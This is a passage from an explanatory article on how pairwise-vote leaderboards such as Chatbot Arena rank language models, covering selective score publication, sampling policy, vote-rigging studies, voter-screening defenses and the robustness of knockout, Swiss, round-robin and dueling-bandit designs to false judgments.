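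That objection is correct. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 averages 1.9, and the best of 50 averages 2.2. The two published gains therefore imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, and the operators' figure implies about 5. With 3,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard error of about 6 points, so the operators' figure is close to what identical variants would produce. The larger gains require variants that differ in quality. In that case, part of the gain is real, because testing helped the developer find the variant voters prefer. It is still an unfair advantage if other developers don't know they can do the same.

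Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within normal noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, they changed the mix of prompts halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking, because its old results no longer reflected how well it would do on the new prompts.

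*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) examines a more drastic change than retiring a model, using 57,477 real Arena votes. Deleting the most influential of 64 models and all its votes moved 28 others by up to ten places. Retirement should usually have less effect, because a retired model's past votes normally remain in the data.

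### What has changed since

Arena's reply disputed several other claims, including the share of open models, which it puts at 40.9 percent rather than 8.8 percent. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9 percent) separately from models with public weights (29.7 percent), and the two add up to 38.6 percent.

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses some of the criticism. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. If a developer tested a model privately before release, the model's score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy also states that all developers may test multiple variants.

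Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. The policy sets no numerical limit, and developers can still withdraw an unreleased model and receive its results privately.

The policy doesn't mention the 2024 sampling rule. It says each public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform," with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and the visitors' experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, version dated April 30) gives more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example.

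Both versions state that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site samples models. That claim is too strong, because reweighting cannot supply votes for pairs that were never compared, such as a retired model and one released later. The Bradley-Terry model infers those results from other pairs, and the inference can fail when preferences contain cycles or visitors' prompts have changed.

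### Tests of vote allocation in 2026

Several studies from 2026 tested other ways to allocate votes, using recorded data or simulated results instead of new votes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues estimated how much each possible comparison would narrow the confidence interval of one chosen model, then added the comparisons expected to narrow it most. After 12 additions, their method had narrowed the interval more on average than a rule modeled on Arena's. The gains were all below 1 percent because each test added so few comparisons. Random pairing barely narrowed the interval, but it was a weak baseline because, with 64 models, only about 3 percent of random pairs include the chosen model. In the simulation, the model with the higher current score always won, so the results also had no noise.

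Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, considered the price of generating answers. Their method looks for the Condorcet winner, so it can rule out a model by showing that it loses to any one opponent. For each model m, it chooses the opponent n with the largest value of

d(p, ½) / (cost of m + cost of n),

where p is m's chance of winning, below one half, and d is the evidence that one comparison provides against an even match. The method therefore buys the most evidence per dollar.

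In one of their examples, A beats B 63 percent of the time and C 65 percent, and B beats C 60 percent. If all answers cost the same, comparing C with A is the fastest way to rule C out. If an answer from A costs 4 and the others cost 1, comparing C with B is better value, because it costs 2 instead of 5. By their formula for the lowest possible cost, this saves about 4 percent overall, or about a third if A's answers cost 19.

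Gharat and colleagues prove that their method's cost approaches the lowest possible as the allowed chance of error approaches zero. On four Arena datasets, it cost 2.4 to 5.9 percent less than a version that ignored prices. Changing the stopping rule reduced the cost by a further 4 to 48 percent, a larger saving on most of the datasets. The method counts only the price of the answers. If a project also pays human judges, their wages may make price differences between models even less important.

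Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested which prompts to use when comparing two models. The table shows how often each way of choosing prompts needed fewer judgments than picking them uniformly at random:

| Preferred prompts | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' preference is hardest to predict | 12% | 38% | 17% |
| The two answers differ most in wording | 43% | 44% | 41% |
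| A language model predicts a clear preference | 57% | 57% | 59% |

The first two rules did worse than uniform sampling on every dataset. Random pairing was often a strong baseline for training data too. If judges are evenly split on a prompt, their answers give little evidence about which model is better overall. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues instead sample more of the prompts on which judges will probably agree, and reweight the results so that this choice doesn't favor either model. Even so, their method beat uniform sampling in fewer than 60 percent of trials.

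Adaptive sampling helped much more in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), where the goal was to learn which model to use for each prompt. After 100 rounds on the benchmark MT-Bench, accuracy approached 80 percent with adaptive sampling but was barely better than guessing with uniform sampling. Adaptive sampling also did substantially better than uniform sampling on about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

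### How many dishonest votes move a model

Arena's visitors are anonymous, and most of their prompts have no single right answer, so a dishonest vote can look like an unusual preference. But the site hides the models' names, so an attacker must first recognize a model from its answer.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated such attacks. Moving a model by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes, and moving it by up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. A four-place rise took 3,127 votes for the fifth-ranked model but only 381 for the lowest-ranked model tested. Low-ranked models usually have fewer votes, so each false vote has more effect.

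An attacker also has to go through many comparisons that don't include the target model. Reaching the target takes less time just after its release, when the site shows it more often. Extra sampling of new models helps their scores settle but makes them easier to attack.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) replayed about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred false votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Attacks were far more efficient when they also included false votes on comparisons without that model, because the Bradley-Terry fit links the scores of all the models.

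More honest votes make a leaderboard harder to manipulate. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that the number of manipulations needed to raise a model grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, about three times as many as the replay above, so an attack should need roughly three times as many false votes. Leaderboards with around 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search, are easier to attack.

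A large number of votes alone gives limited protection against dishonest ones. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 comparisons, all against equally good opponents. Adding 100 false wins raises its win rate to 50.5 percent and its score by about 3.5 points, more than the two-point gap between seventh and tenth place in November 2026.

Some published attacks appear to need even fewer votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the top-ranked model by reversing 3 of 57,477 votes, by deleting 5, or by adding 9. But they could choose the most influential votes from the complete data, which an ordinary visitor can't do, and the models that swapped places were nearly tied. Reversing one vote also swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but separating their confidence intervals took 12. Reporting models as tied when their intervals overlap therefore makes small attacks less useful.

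### Which defenses helped

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test for suspicious voters. It compares each of a person's votes with past votes on the same pair and adds up the evidence that the person votes differently from everyone else. The test checks the total at five randomly chosen points within the person's first 100 votes, so an attacker can't plan around the checks.

They tried it on 25 normal users and 25 suspicious users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless. With the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them suspicious. The reported "true positive rate" of 90 percent is the share of flagged users who were suspicious. The test missed the other 12 suspicious users, often because they behaved normally part of the time. A deliberate attacker could do the same, so the test may perform worse against real attacks.

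Other defenses make false votes more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports simulated attacks that led to work with the site's operators on measures such as bot detection, voting limits and logins. By its analysis, these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. The vote-rigging study tested several defenses and concluded that the site needs stronger ones.

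### False answers among 16 outputs

The basic designs differ in how much damage one false judgment can do. To isolate this effect, suppose honest judges always choose the better output, each match has one judgment, and an attacker can choose which judgments to falsify.

In a knockout, one false answer eliminates the best output. The worst output needs to win four matches, so four false answers can make it the winner.

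In the four-round Swiss tournament described earlier, only five outputs win three or more matches. One false answer against the best output leaves it with three wins, so it loses first place but stays in the top five. A second false answer puts it among the six outputs with two wins. The worst output would lose every match if voters answered honestly, so making it the winner again takes four false answers.

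In a round-robin, each false answer raises one output's Borda score by 1/15 and lowers another's by 1/15. With honest answers, the best output wins 15 matches and the second-best wins 14. A false answer in the match between them swaps the top two places, while any other single false answer against the best output only creates a tie for first place. The worst output needs false answers in all 15 of its matches to win outright, and with 14 it can at best tie.

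The table shows the smallest number of false answers that achieves each result:

| Design | Total judgments | Best output loses first place | Best output leaves the top five | Worst output wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Swiss, four rounds | 32 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Round-robin | 120 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

An attacker who can't choose the match has less power. If a project assigns judges to matches at random and one judge gives one false answer, the chance that the judge's match includes the best output is 4 in 15 for the knockout and 4 in 32 for the Swiss tournament. In the round-robin, only one of the 120 matches lets the judge take first place away from the best output outright.

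The same false answers can hide a harmful response in a search for the worst output. If a knockout advances the more harmful output of each pair, a single false answer eliminates that response. In a Swiss tournament, the response still finishes among the bottom five after one false answer, so a project that reviews all five would find it.

Using several judges per match makes an attack harder but not harmless. In the earlier example, an honest judge prefers the best output to any opponent 73 percent of the time, and that output wins a knockout with seven judges per match 69 percent of the time. If one of the seven always votes against it, its chance of winning the knockout falls to 41 percent.

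### When dishonest judges control the close matches

A minority of dishonest judges can reverse close comparisons but not lopsided ones. Suppose 20 percent of judges always vote for the worse output, and many judges vote on each pair. The better output then wins the majority only if more than 62.5 percent of the honest judges prefer it. The dishonest judges therefore reverse the result for every pair whose Bradley-Terry scores differ by less than about 0.51. If only 10 percent of judges are dishonest, that gap shrinks to about 0.22.

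*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) studies this kind of problem. In its model, a comparison is always correct if two items differ by more than a threshold δ, and an adversary can choose the result if they differ by less. Human judges can make honest mistakes even above the threshold, so each comparison in the model has to be the majority of many human judgments.

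In a knockout, the best output can lose to one that is up to δ worse, which can lose in the next round to one that is up to another δ worse, and so on. With 16 outputs there are four rounds, so the winner may be as much as 4δ below the best.

A round-robin keeps the loss within 2δ. Suppose an output is more than 2δ below the best. Any output it beats is at most δ above it, and therefore more than δ below the best. The best output must then beat all of those outputs and the lower one too, so the best has more wins than the lower one.

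Ajtai and colleagues show how to get the same 2δ guarantee with at most 4n^(3/2) comparisons. For 16 outputs this limit is 256, more than the 120 comparisons in a round-robin. The method saves comparisons only in pools of more than about 66 outputs.

Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues (2018) reduced the number further in *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators*. One of their methods picks an output at random, compares it with all the others, keeps only those that beat it, and repeats. If the best output drops out, it lost to a picked output that is at most δ worse. Every output that remains beat that same picked output, so it is at most 2δ below the best.

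The method is fast because a randomly chosen output beats about half of the others on average. This argument requires the adversary to fix all its answers before the random choices. An adversary who reacts to them can make each chosen output lose to all the others, and the method may then need as many comparisons as a round-robin. For this case, Acharya and colleagues give another algorithm with a slightly weaker guarantee:

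| Method | When the adversary chooses close results | Comparisons | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | At any time | n − 1 | δ × log₂n |
| Round-robin | At any time | n(n − 1)/2 | 2δ |
| Ajtai and colleagues | At any time | At most 4n^(3/2) | 2δ |
| Acharya and colleagues, random choice | In advance | At most 2n on average | 2δ |
| Acharya and colleagues, second method | At any time | Proportional to n × log(1/ε) | 3δ with probability 1 − ε |

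With 20 percent dishonest judges, δ is 0.51, and a knockout among 16 outputs could return an output that honest judges prefer to the best one only 12 percent of the time. With a round-robin or the random-choice method, they would prefer the returned output at least 26 percent of the time. The random-choice method needs at most 32 comparisons on average, compared with 120 for the round-robin, so it is the better of the two if the attackers can't react to its choices.

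### Dueling bandits with false feedback

Other work limits the number of false answers instead of restricting them to close pairs. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) lets an adversary falsify feedback on any pair, up to a total amount C. Its algorithm works without being given C in advance. The algorithm's regret grows in proportion to C and is close to the best possible when there is no false feedback.

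Di, He and Gu (2024) consider a stronger attacker in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. The attacker sees the pair and the honest answer, and can reverse the answer up to C times. A list of d numbers describes each option, so results for one pair also help predict others. Without constants, logarithms and a factor for how lopsided the matches can be, the regret after T comparisons is at most

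d√T + dC.

With 10 numbers per option and 10,000 comparisons, the first term is 1,000. If 100 of the answers are false, the second term is also 1,000, so lying in 1 percent of comparisons doubles the bound. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to C.

Their algorithm gives less weight to answers about options whose estimates are still uncertain, because a false answer there would change the estimates the most. Many adaptive designs favor these comparisons because an honest answer to them is so informative. Giving the answers less weight protects against false ones but also slows learning from honest ones.

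Like the regret bounds for Double Thompson Sampling, these bounds don't show how many judgments a project needs to find the best output. They also depend on the number of false answers rather than the number of dishonest people, so one person who can vote without limit can give all the false answers the bounds allow for.
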